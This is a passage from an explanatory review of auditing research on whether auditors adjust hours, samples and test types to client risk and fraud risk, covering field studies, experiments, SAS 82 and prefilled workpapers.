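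Auditors also didn't clearly find more errors at riskier clients. They reported an average of 8.6 errors at riskier clients and 5.8 at safer ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among large clients, the averages were 11.7 for riskier clients and 11.2 for safer ones. The riskier clients' books may not have been much worse, or the usual tests may have missed the extra errors.

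The lower materiality figures also make it harder to separate looking for errors from dealing with them, because auditors also use materiality to plan their tests. In the sampling formula, the number of items to test is inversely proportional to tolerable error as a share of the balance. If tolerable error moves in line with materiality, cutting materiality from 0.45% of assets to 0.27% calls for about two-thirds more items, even with no change in acceptable detection risk.

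A team that lowered materiality and used the lower figure in its testing should have tested more. Luo did not collect sample sizes, so nobody can check this directly. The extra junior hours are consistent with teams running the usual tests on larger samples. But teams may also have written down a lower figure and then run the same tests on the same number of items.

### The clients and years that are missing

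Only three of the 104 clients had an overall rating above 7. The partners told Luo this was because they turn down clients whose risk they consider very high. Refusing an audit is about the strongest response to risk a firm can make, but it leaves no audit file for researchers to study.

Losing those clients also makes any response among the remaining ones harder to detect. Suppose the correlation between risk and testing would be 0.4 if the firms audited every client that applied, and that turning away the riskiest clients halves the spread of risk. The correlation among accepted clients would then be about 0.21. With 97 clients, the chance of a statistically significant result would fall from about 98% to 54%. The same problem affects any study of audit files from firms that screen their clients.

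The coarse split at 3 seems to matter less. Luo's conclusions did not change when the analysis used three risk groups instead of two, or when the regression for audit hours used the full range of ratings.

The firms chose to take part, and they supplied far fewer clients than Luo had requested. They knew a researcher would look at their procedures, so they probably picked files that made them look diligent. That selection would make a response to risk easier to find, which gives Luo's negative results on the types of test a little more weight. But the ten firms were recruited through personal contacts and may not be typical of small Chinese firms.

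Luo's data also contain only one year for each client, so they can show a response to risk across clients but not over time. They therefore cannot establish Luo's claim of "the insensitivity of audit programs to changes in audit risk."

That year was also unusual because the firms were applying the new standards for the first time, and some may have been working from audit programs they had written under the old ones. In *Study on the Performance of 2006 Auditing Standards and Quality-improvement Strategy*, Han, Zheng and Zhang (2010) surveyed Big 4 and domestic firms in China. They judged that the new standards were working well overall, but found that auditors had some trouble understanding the essence of the risk-based approach.

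Cao, Li and Zhang (2015) found in *Audit mode change, corporate governance and audit effort* that the switch to risk-based auditing strengthened the link between audit effort and the quality of a client's corporate governance. China's "Big Ten" audit firms responded to governance risk better than smaller firms did. One would therefore expect the weakest response in Luo's sample, which consists of smaller firms in their first year under the new rules.

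## Studies in which testing did follow risk

Luo's data on hours were too imprecise to show whether the ten Chinese firms had responded to risk, but studies of large audit firms have mostly found that riskier clients get more hours. *The Production of Audit Services* (O'Keefe, Simunic and Stein, 1994) analyzed 249 audits by one large international firm from 1986 to 1989. The researchers estimated how the hours of partners, managers, seniors and junior staff depended on the client's size, complexity and risk. Hours rose with inherent risk but were not clearly related to how much the team relied on the client's controls.

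Their risk measure was crude, with only two grades, and relied on the partner's judgment after the audit. As with Luo's ratings, some of the link could therefore exist because the hours worked affected the risk rating.

Bell, Knechel and Willingham (1994), in *An Exploratory Analysis of the Determinants of Audit Engagement Resource Allocations*, reexamined the same 249 audits. They first predicted each client's audit hours from its assets, because size affects hours far more than any other factor. The smallest tenth of clients averaged 257 hours and the largest tenth 5,700. They then looked at which clients got more or fewer hours than predicted.

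Low inherent risk went with fewer audit hours at large clients, and high inherent risk went with more hours at small ones. Among the 86 clients with more than $25 million in assets, 57% of those with fewer hours than predicted had low inherent risk, compared with 23% of those with more hours than predicted. In the final model, a low rating went with 670 fewer hours. Among the 163 smaller clients, a low rating made no clear difference, but a high rating added about 21 hours for every $1 million of assets. For a client with $10 million in assets, that is about 210 extra hours, and clients of about that size averaged 527 hours in total.

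The 670 hours is an average over clients of very different sizes, so it is a poor guide to any one of them. Audits of clients with around $40 million in assets took only 934 hours in total. Bell and his co-authors also tried 27 client and audit characteristics in the model, in many combinations, and kept the ones that worked, which makes the remaining results look more certain than they are. Inherent risk stayed in the model for both groups of clients, which is somewhat reassuring.

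Neither the quality of a client's controls nor the team's reliance on them had a detectable link with hours. This is weak evidence that auditors ignored control risk, because only about one team in ten relied on controls to a moderate or greater extent, which left little variation to study. A team that relies on controls also has to test them first, which can use up the hours it saves elsewhere.

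### Business risk and legal risk

In the 1990s, several large firms adopted business risk auditing, an approach that starts with the client's business. Bell, Doogar and Solomon (2008), in *Audit Labor Usage and Fees under Business Risk Auditing*, examined 165 audits from 2002 by a firm that had adopted it. Auditors of every rank spent more hours on clients with higher business risk ratings.

That is a broader response than in the 1980s data, where low risk at a large client significantly reduced only the hours of junior staff. Between 1989 and 2002, total hours fell by about 10% while partners' and managers' hours rose by about 40%, according to a summary of the study in *Responsiveness of auditors to the audit risk standards* (Niemi, Knechel and colleagues, 2018).

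Business risk, however, is different from the risk of a wrong figure. A company close to bankruptcy may keep good books, but its auditor is more likely to be sued if the company fails. Bell and co-authors used confidential survey data on 422 audits to study who pays for this legal risk. They found that audit firms put more hours into clients with high business risk but did not charge more per hour, and concluded that the firms were recovering the cost by billing extra time.

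If so, some of the extra work at risky clients may be meant to protect the audit firm. A thicker file would help in court even if the team hadn't aimed its tests at the accounts most likely to be wrong. Researchers can't tell from total hours whether the extra work was aimed at those accounts or done to protect the firm.

### Finland in 1996 and 2010

Niemi and colleagues examined whether auditors changed their behavior after Finland adopted the international risk standards and began independent inspections. They compared 81 audits from 1996 with 59 from 2010, all by large international firms. Partners recorded whether each client's inherent risk was above average.

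In 1996, auditors spent no more hours on riskier clients than on other clients of similar size and complexity. In 2010, they spent an estimated 2.7 times as many hours on the riskier clients, although the estimate is very imprecise (p = 0.071).

The authors attribute this mainly to lighter audits of low-risk clients, where hours fell by about 35% (p = 0.022). Doing less work where risk is low is a proper response to risk, and Brady Martz described doing this after SAS 145. The estimated increase in hours at riskier clients was about 80% but was not statistically significant (p = 0.158), so a large rise there is also possible.

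Results also varied with the measure of risk. In both 1996 and 2010, auditors spent no detectable extra hours on clients with a lot of inventory and receivables, which are hard to audit. They spent far less time on companies run by their owners than on others in 1996, but most of that gap had closed by 2010.

An earlier draft, *Unintended consequences of changes in the regulatory landscape on the statutory audit*, gives reason for caution because it found no detectable change between 1996 and 2010 in the link between inherent risk and total hours (p = 0.585). It covers the same audits, but its model let the effect of every client characteristic, not only risk, vary by year.

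In the draft, only partners and managers became more responsive to risk (p = 0.072), and that result weakened (p = 0.205) when the sample included only firms with audits in both years. Junior staff's hours in 2010 did not follow risk. The published paper reports that its own results hold when the sample is limited to the same firms. Still, the finding is not firm, because it appears or disappears with reasonable changes to the model, and 140 audits may be too few to settle the question.

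### Stronger evidence or more of it

None of these studies shows what the auditors did with the extra time. Blay and colleagues, who scored evidence by its independence from management, tried to find out. They used files from 1996 to 1999 for 78 clients of one office of a Big 4 firm. Most of the office's clients were technology companies. Of the 78 clients in the sample, 66 were publicly traded, and none was in its first year with the firm.

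The study covers only the revenue cycle, meaning sales and the collection of money from customers. The firm's partners thought this part of the audit especially risky, so if auditors do adjust their testing to risk, it should be easier to see there. The audit teams rated inherent and control risk as low, medium or high, which the researchers coded as 1, 2 and 3.

For each client, the researchers calculated the average independence score of the tests, the share of revenue testing done at year-end, and the share of all audit hours spent testing revenue. The table gives the estimated effect of raising a rating by one. The models adjust for client size, industry, public ownership, years with the firm and the other two features of the plan.

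| Risk measure in the model | Evidence score (1 to 3) | Year-end share of revenue testing | Revenue testing as share of all audit hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk alone | +0.20 (p = 0.008) | +3.3 points (p = 0.10) | +2.4 points (p = 0.003) |
| Control risk alone | +0.03 (p = 0.76) | +1.0 point (p = 0.66) | +3.9 points (p < 0.0001) |
| Inherent risk, with control risk held fixed | +0.21 (p = 0.007) | +3.4 points (p = 0.11) | +0.8 points (p = 0.31) |
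| Control risk, with inherent risk held fixed | −0.05 (p = 0.55) | −0.3 points (p = 0.90) | +3.6 points (p < 0.0001) |
| The two ratings multiplied | +0.01 (p = 0.72) | +0.5 points (p = 0.47) | +1.0 point (p < 0.0001) |

These effects are sizable. Moving from low to high inherent risk raises the average evidence score by about 0.4. A team running ten tests could achieve that by replacing two client-prepared documents with evidence obtained directly from outsiders. Moving from low to high control risk raises revenue testing from about 6% of the audit's hours to about 14%, if everything else about the client is average.

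The auditors seem to have treated the two risks as different problems. They looked for evidence that management could not influence when an account was prone to error, and did more testing when controls were weak. Both responses make sense. Checking more of the managers' own records won't help much if the main worry is that managers are overstating sales, but a larger sample will catch more of the errors that careless bookkeeping has left throughout the accounts.

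This may also explain why the link with evidence quality disappears when the two ratings are multiplied, as in the audit risk model. A client with high inherent risk and low control risk (3 × 1) gets the same score as a client with the opposite ratings (1 × 3), even though the teams wanted stronger evidence from the first and more testing at the second. A researcher who used only the combined score would have concluded that the choice of evidence was unrelated to risk.

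Blay and colleagues argue that auditors who use a single combined rating could lose the same information. Their data fit that argument for the quality of evidence, but the loss is small for the amount of testing. The model accounts for 67% of the variation in testing between clients when it uses the separate ratings, and 64% when it uses the combined rating instead, with the other factors included both times.

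The paper's text and tables give different results, which is a serious flaw. The figures here come from the tables. In the text, higher inherent risk goes with less revenue testing once control risk is in the model, which the authors interpret as auditors trading quantity for quality. The table shows no such trade-off. The text also reports no significant link between the multiplied ratings and the amount of testing, but the table shows a strong one.

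The text gives an effect of 44.5 for a one-step increase in control risk, so it may describe an earlier version of the analysis that measured revenue testing in hours rather than as a share of the audit. In both versions, higher inherent risk went with stronger evidence and higher control risk went with more testing.

Another problem is that the notes under the tables reverse the evidence scale, giving outside evidence a score of 1 and the client's own documents a 3. If that were right, the auditors would have gathered weaker evidence for riskier clients. The notes are probably wrong, because the main text scores outside evidence as 3 and its examples and conclusions fit that score. But the inconsistency means the finding deserves less weight.

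The two ratings were also closely correlated (0.75), so their separate effects can be seen in relatively few clients. It would be useful to check whether the split between stronger evidence and more testing also appears in another firm's files.

A study of 60 clients of an American Big 4 firm offers some evidence that testing follows risk. It examined how auditors' ratings of management's integrity related to their risk assessments, their plans and the errors they found. Lower ratings were initially associated with higher assessed risk, more persuasive evidence, and differences in the timing and extent of testing. Most of these links disappeared once the researchers controlled for whether the client had errors in the prior year.

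Two links remained: auditors who doubted management's integrity sought more persuasive evidence than their risk ratings alone would explain, and they were more likely to find misstatements. The first is similar to what Blay and colleagues found. The second suggests that the integrity ratings were informative, though auditors who distrust a manager may also find more misstatements because they look harder.

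The role of prior-year errors fits Mock and Wright's 1993 result. Perhaps auditors respond mainly to problems they have already seen at a client, and their other risk ratings partly reflect those problems.

Auditors do not always act on integrity ratings, however. *Establishing a baseline for assessing the frequency of auditors' comments* (2008) reports an experiment in which 152 managers and 342 seniors from five of the six largest firms planned an audit for a written case. The researchers varied the client's integrity rating, but the auditors did not adjust their plans in response. This reverses the usual pattern, in which auditors respond more clearly in experiments than in real files.

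### The same client in a riskier year

Nearly all of this evidence compares one client with another. The best evidence on whether auditors respond when a client's own risk changes comes from a study of what happens when a new partner takes over an audit, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017). It uses confidential PCAOB data on more than 3,300 public companies that six large American firms audited between 2008 and 2014. The data include total hours and the audit firm's own risk rating of each client.

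The firms use different rating systems, so the researchers converted the ratings to a common five-step scale. Their model includes a separate baseline for every client, so it compares a company's audit in one year with its audits in other years. It also adjusts for changes in the company's size, debt, profits, growth and other factors.

When a client's rating rose by one step, audit hours rose by about 3.4% (95% confidence interval about 2% to 4.5%, based on 17,568 client-years). For the median audit of 6,530 hours, that is roughly 220 more hours.

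This is clear evidence of a response over time, and the timing of the ratings strengthens it. Audit firms assign ratings early in planning, around April or May for a large company with a December year-end. Most of the work comes later, so a long and difficult audit is unlikely to have caused that year's rating.

Other factors could still have raised both the risk rating and the hours. If a client buys another company, for example, the auditors may rate the client as riskier, and they also have a second set of books to audit. Gipper and colleagues adjust for acquisitions when they study audit quality, but not in their model of hours, so some of the 3.4% may be extra work that the team would have had to do whatever the rating.

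Whether 3.4% is a weak response depends on how much one step raises risk, which cannot be determined from the data. Suppose the formula calls for 32 sample items for an account, and a quarter of audit hours vary with sample size. If one step doubled the combined inherent and control risk, the sample should grow to 46 items and total hours by about 11%, so 3.4% would be too little. But 3.4% would be about right if one step raised the risk by a fifth, because the sample should then grow to about 36 items and total hours by about 3%.

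Managers and staff apparently worked most of the extra hours. In the data for 2008 to 2011, the combined hours of all partners barely changed with the risk rating, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a rise of 3.4%. The data for 2012 to 2014 cover only the partner in charge, and the estimate is too imprecise to show whether that partner's hours rose with risk. This pattern is closer to Luo's finding of more junior hours than to the 2002 audits, in which hours rose with risk at every rank. It also fits somewhat poorly with the PCAOB's instruction to match the skill of the staff to the risk.

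### Why the findings differ

The two sets of studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, partly because the response that Gipper and colleagues detected is far too weak for a small study to find. With 100 client-years of similar data, a researcher would have about a 7% chance of getting a significant result, compared with 5% if risk had no effect. Mock and Wright's 1993 failure to find more testing at clients whose risk had risen is therefore no reason to doubt the later result.

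The PCAOB data show that audit hours respond to the risk rating, but not that the response is large. After allowing for the other factors in the model, changes in the rating account for only about 0.2% of the remaining variation in hours. This is partly because ratings seldom change, and at least half of all client-years fall in the middle step. Someone who looked through a few dozen files would therefore be right to say that audit effort hardly seemed to follow risk.

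Mock and Wright measured planned tests, while most of the favorable results concern total hours. Hours can rise at a risky client even if the plan stays the same, because each test takes longer when records are missing or the staff can't explain the figures. In the 1994 study, Bell and colleagues noted that auditors of small clients with poor accounting systems spend much of their time doing accounting work. If those clients also have high risk ratings, hours will rise with risk even where the team plans the same tests for every client.

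Whether a study measured hours or tests is probably the most important difference between the two sets of studies, but it doesn't explain all the results. Blay and colleagues found that risk was linked to the kind of evidence auditors gathered as well as to the time they spent. Mock and Wright's 1999 study found some links between risk and the nature of tests but none with their extent, which is the opposite of what a simple contrast between hours and tests would predict. Blay and colleagues may have found a link partly because their way of scoring evidence picks up changes that a count of tests misses. Nobody seems to have applied both measures to the same files.

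Industry is a less promising explanation. Blay and colleagues point out that their clients were very different from the mature manufacturers in earlier research, and describe them as high-risk. But at least half of these clients had the lowest rating for both risks in the revenue cycle. Mock and Wright's 1999 sample included many high-technology manufacturers, while the 1980s audits that showed a response included ordinary manufacturers and merchandisers.

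Client size is a more plausible explanation. In the 1980s audits, a low risk rating reduced hours at large clients, and a high rating raised them at small ones. Luo's inventory figures also varied with client size, running in opposite directions at large and small clients. Estimating one effect for clients of all sizes would partly hide the first pattern and could miss the second completely. The PCAOB data come mostly from big companies, so they can't show whether auditors of small private businesses respond in the same way.

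Elder and Allen (2003), in *A Longitudinal Field Investigation of Auditor Risk Assessments and Sample Size Decisions*, measured testing by sample size instead of hours. The formula links sample size directly to risk, but even a perfect match between ratings and sample sizes would not prove that the ratings came first. In an experiment described in *An Experimental Assessment of Recent Professional Developments in Nonstatistical Audit Sampling Guidance*, 149 experienced auditors used the AICPA's aid for choosing a sample. They tended to "work backward," picking inputs that gave a sample size they already found acceptable.

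Auditors may work backward, choosing a risk rating to fit the tests. This is a bigger worry for studies that match ratings to tests in the same part of the file, as Blay and colleagues did, than for the PCAOB data. In the PCAOB data, the rating covers the whole client, and the firm sets it months before most of the work.

Auditors may also leave a program unchanged because the previous year's tests already address the risks. In a 2020 survey covered by the Journal of Accountancy, only 41% of respondents said they had changed their overall audit approach in response to the risks they noted, but almost all of those risks had also appeared in the previous year's audit.

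## How auditors change their plans when they see a risk of fraud

A team can sensibly repeat last year's tests if they still cover the same risks, but the case for repeating them is weaker when the risk is fraud. Unlike a clerk who mistypes an invoice, a finance director who invents sales very likely does it with the auditor in mind. After a few audits, the director will know which records the team checks, which warehouses it visits and which items it treats as too small to matter.

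Shibano (1990), in *Assessing Audit Risk from Errors and Irregularities*, distinguished nonstrategic audit risk, which comes from accidental errors, from strategic audit risk, which comes from deliberate misstatements. Deliberate misstatements create strategic risk because the client's managers can respond to what they expect the auditor to do.

Suppose a company has ten warehouses, one of them is short of stock, and the auditors count the same three every year. If the shortage is accidental and equally likely to be in any of them, the auditors have a 30% chance of finding it. If managers are hiding it, they will keep it out of those three warehouses, and the auditors won't find it. Counting six warehouses won't help if the managers know in advance which six. Three unannounced visits to warehouses picked at random would bring the chance back to 30%.

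Doing more of the same test also helps little if the client can fake the evidence. SAS 82, the AICPA's 1997 standard on fraud (preserved as the PCAOB's *AU Section 316A*), warns that an outsider working with the client may send the auditor a false confirmation. Suppose that $100,000 of the $2 million in receivables from the earlier example is fictitious. If every letter about a fictitious debt exposed it, a team that sent 60 letters would miss the fraud only about 5% of the time. If accomplices sent convincing replies to nine in ten of the letters about fictitious debts, the team would miss the fraud 74% of the time with 60 letters and 55% of the time with 120. It would need about 600 letters to get back to 5%. If a different test exposed half the fictitious debts it checked, the team would miss the fraud only 22% of the time with 60 items.

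Extra hours are a poor measure of how well auditors respond to fraud risk. Choosing different tests, or making the usual ones harder to predict, matters more.

Houston, Peters and Pratt (1999) found that the audit risk model described how auditors planned for errors but not how they planned for fraud. The auditors may still have planned well. The model holds in principle, but a team can't work out its detection risk from its sample size without knowing how well the client has hidden the fraud.

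### More hours, same tests

SAS 82 required auditors to assess the risk of fraud specifically. Zimbelman (1997), in *The Effects of SAS No. 82 on Auditors' Attention to Fraud Risk*, tested how such a requirement might affect auditors by having 108 of them work through a case on a computer. Some rated the risks of intentional and unintentional misstatement separately, while others made a single overall assessment.

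According to a summary by Fortvingler and Szívós in *Different Approaches to Fraud Risk Assessment and Their Implications on Audit Planning*, the auditors who made separate ratings spent longer reading the warning signs of fraud, were more sensitive to fraud risk, and budgeted more hours for the higher-risk case. But they did not plan different kinds of tests.

Fortvingler and Szívós list three possible reasons. Auditors may not know which tests would catch a fraud, may doubt that changing the plan would work, or may think that no change is needed. Training would help auditors who don't know which tests to choose, but not those who know and think no change is needed.

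Some auditors seem to know more than their plans show. In *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, Asare and Wright (2004) gave 69 auditors a case based on a fraud that had led to enforcement action by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Some auditors received a standard audit program and others had to write their own. Asare and Wright compared the planned tests with a benchmark validated by a panel of experts. Auditors without the standard program designed more effective tests and were more likely to consult a fraud expert.

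Asare and Wright also gave some auditors a standard checklist of fraud risks. Auditors without the checklist rated the risk higher, which was more accurate because the case was about a real fraud. Auditors who gave higher ratings were more inclined to call in a fraud expert, but their audit programs were no more effective.

Seeing more risk can even make the plan worse. Fortvingler and Szívós describe a 2011 experiment in which Hammersley and colleagues told some audit seniors that the client had serious weaknesses in its controls. Those seniors rated the fraud risk higher but produced lower-quality plans, typically because they enlarged samples instead of choosing tests aimed at fraud. The seniors worked alone, though, and on a real audit a manager or partner would normally review the plan and might catch some of the problems before testing began.

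Cost may be another reason to stick with familiar tests. In *Are auditors sensitive enough to fraud?*, Makkawi and Schick (2003) asked 48 auditors at one of the largest international firms which tests they would use when changes in the economy and the client's industry made fraud more likely. They explained the auditors' choices partly as a trade-off between effectiveness and efficiency. A larger sample is easier to budget for than an unfamiliar test, which takes time to design and may find nothing.

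### Audits after SAS 82

SAS 82, which took effect for audits of periods ending on or after December 15, 1997, required auditors to consider fraud risk when designing their tests. They also had to record in the working papers the fraud risk factors they found and how they responded. Suggested responses included arriving unannounced to count cash or stock, speaking to major customers as well as writing to them, opening boxes in the warehouse, and checking whether stacks of goods were hollow.

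However, the standard also allowed auditors to decide that their planned tests were enough, so a team could find several fraud risk factors and still comply without changing its plan.

A study of 202 clients of three large audit firms examined two years of audits after the standard came out. Teams changed their plans in response to fraud risk in about 20% of the first year's audits and 31% of the second year's. The study counted changes to the nature, extent or timing of tests, the use of more experienced staff, and any added or dropped procedures.

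Teams that documented fraud risk factors were more likely to change the audit plan. The extent of testing, the choice of staff, and decisions to add or drop procedures were all related to the number and type of these factors and to the client's overall risk. This result is better than one would expect from Zimbelman's experiment, because adding or dropping a procedure can change the kind of evidence the team collects. The researchers concluded that auditors were now adjusting their work for fraud risk, and noted that this differed somewhat from earlier research on audit programs in general.

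The sample has no audits from before SAS 82, so it is harder to say that the standard caused the change. The rise between the two years could mean that teams were learning to apply the standard, but the clients may also have become riskier. In most of the audits, the auditors did not change their plan in response to fraud risk. Whether too many plans went unchanged depends on how many clients posed an unusual risk of fraud.

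The documentation rule makes the result even harder to interpret, because it gave teams another reason to choose their tests first and then record risks to match. For example, a team that intended to keep its plan had a reason to write down fewer risks.

Auditors may also worry about leaving a record of what they knew. Eutsler, Nickell and Robb (2016) studied frauds that appeared in SEC enforcement releases between 1995 and 2012. Auditors were more likely to face enforcement action if they had warned in their report on the last fraudulent accounts that the client might not survive. Financial distress is a risk factor for fraud, so the researchers suggest that regulators may in effect penalize auditors for documenting that they knew of the risk.

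Many firms met the new requirement with long checklists, according to Brigham Young University. Zimbelman thought these checklists made auditors focus too much on executives' attitudes and character and neglect other factors. SAS 82 itself cautioned that fraud risk factors are hard to rank or combine into a useful prediction. A team that does more work because it ticked more boxes may therefore not be responding to the client's real risk.

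### Getting auditors to choose different tests

Hoffman and Zimbelman (2009), in *Do Strategic Reasoning and Brainstorming Help Auditors Change Their Standard Audit Procedures*, tried two ways to improve auditors' plans: strategic reasoning, in which audit managers thought about how the client might be hiding a fraud from them, and group brainstorming. All the managers planned tests for the same high-risk case, and a panel of fraud experts had identified which changes to the standard procedures would be effective.

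Both methods led to more effective changes. Using them together was not significantly better than using either alone, so a firm could get much of the benefit by having one manager think through how the client would hide a fraud. The results also suggest that auditors can find better tests when prompted to look for them. But since every case carried a high risk of fraud, the experiment can't show whether the managers would have left the plan unchanged for a low-risk client. If a method makes auditors add unusual tests for every client, it might catch more fraud, but testing still wouldn't depend on the client's risk.

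Popova (2018), in *Integration of Fraud Risk in the Risk of Material Misstatement*, compared high and low fraud risk. Some auditors rated inherent, control and fraud risk, while others rated only the risk of error and the risk of fraud. The two groups were about equally sensitive to risk, but the second group responded better when fraud risk was high, using more procedures outside the standard program and assigning more experienced staff.

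Popova's result seems to conflict with Zimbelman's finding that separate ratings of fraud risk did not lead to different tests. But the two studies made different comparisons, because both of Popova's groups rated fraud risk in some form. Popova's auditors had also worked under two decades of fraud standards that Zimbelman's had not, and may have known more about how to respond.

A risk rating may be too general to help auditors plan. In the 2008 thesis *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, Simon points out that auditors can distrust a client's managers, and so rate fraud risk as high, without having any idea how those managers would commit fraud. Simon prompted some auditors to connect the warning signs with what the managers wanted to achieve. For example, a client may have raised many customers' credit limits without increasing its allowance for bad debts. If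 its managers want to report another year of rising profits, they may be selling to customers who can't pay and deliberately understating the losses.

The prompted auditors did not list more fraud risks overall, but more of the risks they listed were relevant to the fraud in the case. Auditors who listed a greater number of relevant risks then chose a greater number of relevant tests, and the same pattern held for irrelevant risks and tests. The prompt clearly helped auditors find the right risks, but it is less certain that the risks they found affected which tests they chose, because more capable auditors may have done better at both.

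Simon's argument fits evidence about real clients. Bedard and Graham (2002) found that auditors' decisions to use substantive tests were more directly linked to the specific risk factors they had identified than to their risk ratings. Studies that compare the tests in audit files only with risk ratings may therefore understate how much auditors respond to what they know about a client.

Auditors can also change a plan without responding to the risk. In *Revising Audit Plans to Address Fraud Risk*, Bauer, Hillison and colleagues (2021) gave auditors last year's plan and a case with signs of fraud. Some auditors decided on this year's plan, and others advised on it. The researchers prompted some auditors in each role to revise the plan in an unconventional way.

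The auditors who made the decision kept last year's plan if they didn't receive the prompt. Those who received it adopted the unconventional plan regardless of the fraud risk, partly because they believed the PCAOB wanted it. The advisers' choices were strongly linked to their own risk assessments, with or without the prompt, and were closer to what experts recommended. If the researchers had recorded only whether the plan changed, they would have concluded that the prompt worked.

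The Journal of Accountancy's *Auditing best practices* (2023), in which five academics draw lessons from 40 studies of fraud, recommends that auditors seek advice from others on the team. It also reports that auditors respond better to evidence of fraud when their supervisors support them in following it up, and that this support doesn't make them less efficient where fraud risk is low. Responding this way is closer to what auditing standards require than a general increase in unusual tests.

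### What teams do on real audits

Brainstorming also seems to help in real audits. Brazel, Carpenter and Jenkins (2010), in *Auditors’ Use of Brainstorming in the Consideration of Fraud*, surveyed auditors about the sessions on 179 audits and found that the quality of the sessions varied considerably. Teams that held better sessions used tests such as surprise inventory checks, according to NC State (2010). The sessions may explain only part of this, because a careful team is likely to hold a good discussion and choose good tests anyway.

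*An Audit Partner-Led Field Intervention in Fraud Brainstorming* avoids some of that difficulty because it is a field experiment that varied the guidance partners received on leading the sessions. With the guidance, teams talked more about how managers might commit fraud and identified more fraud risks, including new ones. The guidance was also associated with the share of responses that changed the nature of tests rather than their extent.

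Susan Albring, Mark Beasley and Omar Watts surveyed experienced auditors about audits they had recently completed, and the Journal of Accountancy's *Gauging risk assessment and response processes* (2020) describes the results. The researchers received 83 responses from 21 firms, each covering one audit, mostly of businesses with revenue below $500 million. The auditors described up to two risks each, for a total of 81 fraud risks and 76 others.

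Forty-one percent of respondents changed their approach, which amounts to about 34 of the 83 audits. Their changes included closer supervision, more experienced staff, more substantive testing and less predictable tests. Beasley said the main response was to change the staff rather than the procedures. Teams were more likely to make their tests unpredictable in response to fraud risks, and more likely to add experienced staff in response to other risks.

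Auditors may rank their priorities differently when asked what matters. In a study of fraud risk factors in Jordan, they rated changes to the nature and extent of tests as more important than changes to the timing of tests or to the audit team.

Auditors carried out substantive tests for all but two of the risks they described, so the other teams did not ignore the risks. The 41% is not evidence of an improvement on the 20% and 31% in the earlier study of 202 clients, because that study looked for responses to fraud risk across all its audits, while the auditors in this survey described particular risks of any kind.

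More worryingly, the survey found that managers overriding the controls was among the most common risks, but 90% of the controls auditors identified as relevant were manual, and managers can override those too. Auditors planned to rely on relatively few of these controls, perhaps for that reason.

The SEC's *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* says that PCAOB inspections consistently find insufficient responses to fraud risks. In some cases, auditors only made inquiries and did not test the details. Inquiries alone are particularly weak against fraud, since a manager who would falsify the accounts would presumably also lie about them. The inspectors' examples don't show how common this problem is.

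Beasley wondered whether some teams reason that a risk can be left alone because it has never caused a problem. Past results are much better evidence about errors than about fraud. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a client has been running a fraud for the past five years. If each year's audit had a 50% chance of catching it, five clean audits would reduce that probability to less than half a percent. If the managers know the tests well enough to cut the chance of being caught to 10% a year, five clean audits would reduce the probability of fraud only to about 6%.

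## Last year's file, partner preferences and inspection risk

A team that leaves a risk alone because it has never caused trouble has at least thought about the risk. But auditors may also repeat last year's answers because those answers are already on the form. Some audit firms copy last year's risk ratings and the evidence for them into this year's working papers, and the team edits whatever has changed. Others give teams a blank form and keep last year's ratings in a separate file.

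*Prepopulating Audit Workpapers with Prior Year Assessments* (Bonner, Majors and Ritter, 2018) reports an experiment in which auditors whose forms were already filled in with last year's risk ratings were less accurate about risks that had changed than auditors with blank forms. The filled-in forms lowered accuracy because auditors more often kept last year's rating and also worked faster. The effect was smaller, but still present, among auditors who seemed to care more about accuracy. Filled-in forms are common in practice. Of the auditors in the experiment, 22% had used only filled-in forms at work, 28% only blank ones, and 50% both.

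### Ratings on filled-in and blank forms

In *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy*, Bonner and Majors (2025) repeated the experiment with 111 staff auditors from several firms, who averaged 14 months' experience. The auditors read about a client's current circumstances and rated 19 risks from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Since the previous year, eight of the risks had risen, six had fallen and five had stayed the same. All the auditors could look up last year's ratings, but only some had a form already filled in with them.

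Their firm also asked about half the auditors with each kind of form to focus on whether each risk had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and not to worry about the exact number. It explained that raising a rating when risk had risen would help the team catch misstatements, and that lowering one when risk had fallen would save hours.

| Average number of correct ratings | Filled-in form | Filled-in form with instruction | Blank form | Blank form with instruction |
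|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed risks moved in the right direction (out of 14) | 7.39 | 9.26 | 9.82 | 10.11 |
| Unchanged risks given the same rating (out of 5) | 4.57 | 4.48 | 3.14 | 3.89 |

Without the instruction, auditors with filled-in forms got barely half of the 14 changed risks right. Those with blank forms did clearly better but still got about four wrong. So the filled-in form accounts for only about a third of the errors that auditors using it made on changed risks.

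Auditors rated unchanged risks more accurately on filled-in forms, getting an average of 4.57 out of five right, compared with 3.14 on blank forms. If the same error rates held in other years, filled-in forms would produce more correct ratings overall whenever fewer than about 62% of the risks had changed. For example, if four of 20 risks had changed, auditors would get about 17 ratings right on filled-in forms and 13 on blank ones.

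The experiment was therefore a hard test for filled-in forms, since 14 of 19 risks changed. But counting correct ratings gives every mistake equal weight. An auditor who raises a rating needlessly may waste some hours, while one who misses a real increase may also miss a material misstatement, so a firm could reasonably accept several needless increases to avoid one missed increase.

### Why auditors keep the old rating

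Bonner and Majors propose three reasons why auditors keep a rating that is already on the form. The first is implied endorsement: because the firm put the rating there, an auditor who is unsure may assume the firm approves of keeping it. They cite an experiment by McKenzie and colleagues (2006) in which people could read either of two summaries. People chose a summary more often when it was the only one on the desk, and they were more likely to think the experimenter wanted them to read it.

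Another possible reason is that people tend to expect to regret a mistake more if they made it by changing something than by leaving it alone. The third reason is that changing a rating takes more mental effort than keeping it. An auditor needs only a few consistent facts to keep a 3, but changing it means comparing this year's facts with last year's and then deciding between a 4 and a 5.

The data give some support to endorsement and effort as explanations. Without the instruction, auditors who felt most strongly that it was acceptable to keep the old rating when unsure got about 3.4 fewer changed risks right on filled-in forms than on blank ones. Among those who felt this least, the difference was about 1.1 and not statistically significant. Auditors who cared least about accuracy gave about 3.4 fewer correct ratings on filled-in forms than on blank ones, and those who cared most gave about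 0.6 fewer.

This evidence is fairly weak, since neither pattern would be significant on a standard two-sided test. The auditors also described their attitudes after the task, so those who had kept many old ratings may have been more inclined to call that acceptable. An auditor who cares little about accuracy could also keep a rating for reasons other than saving effort.

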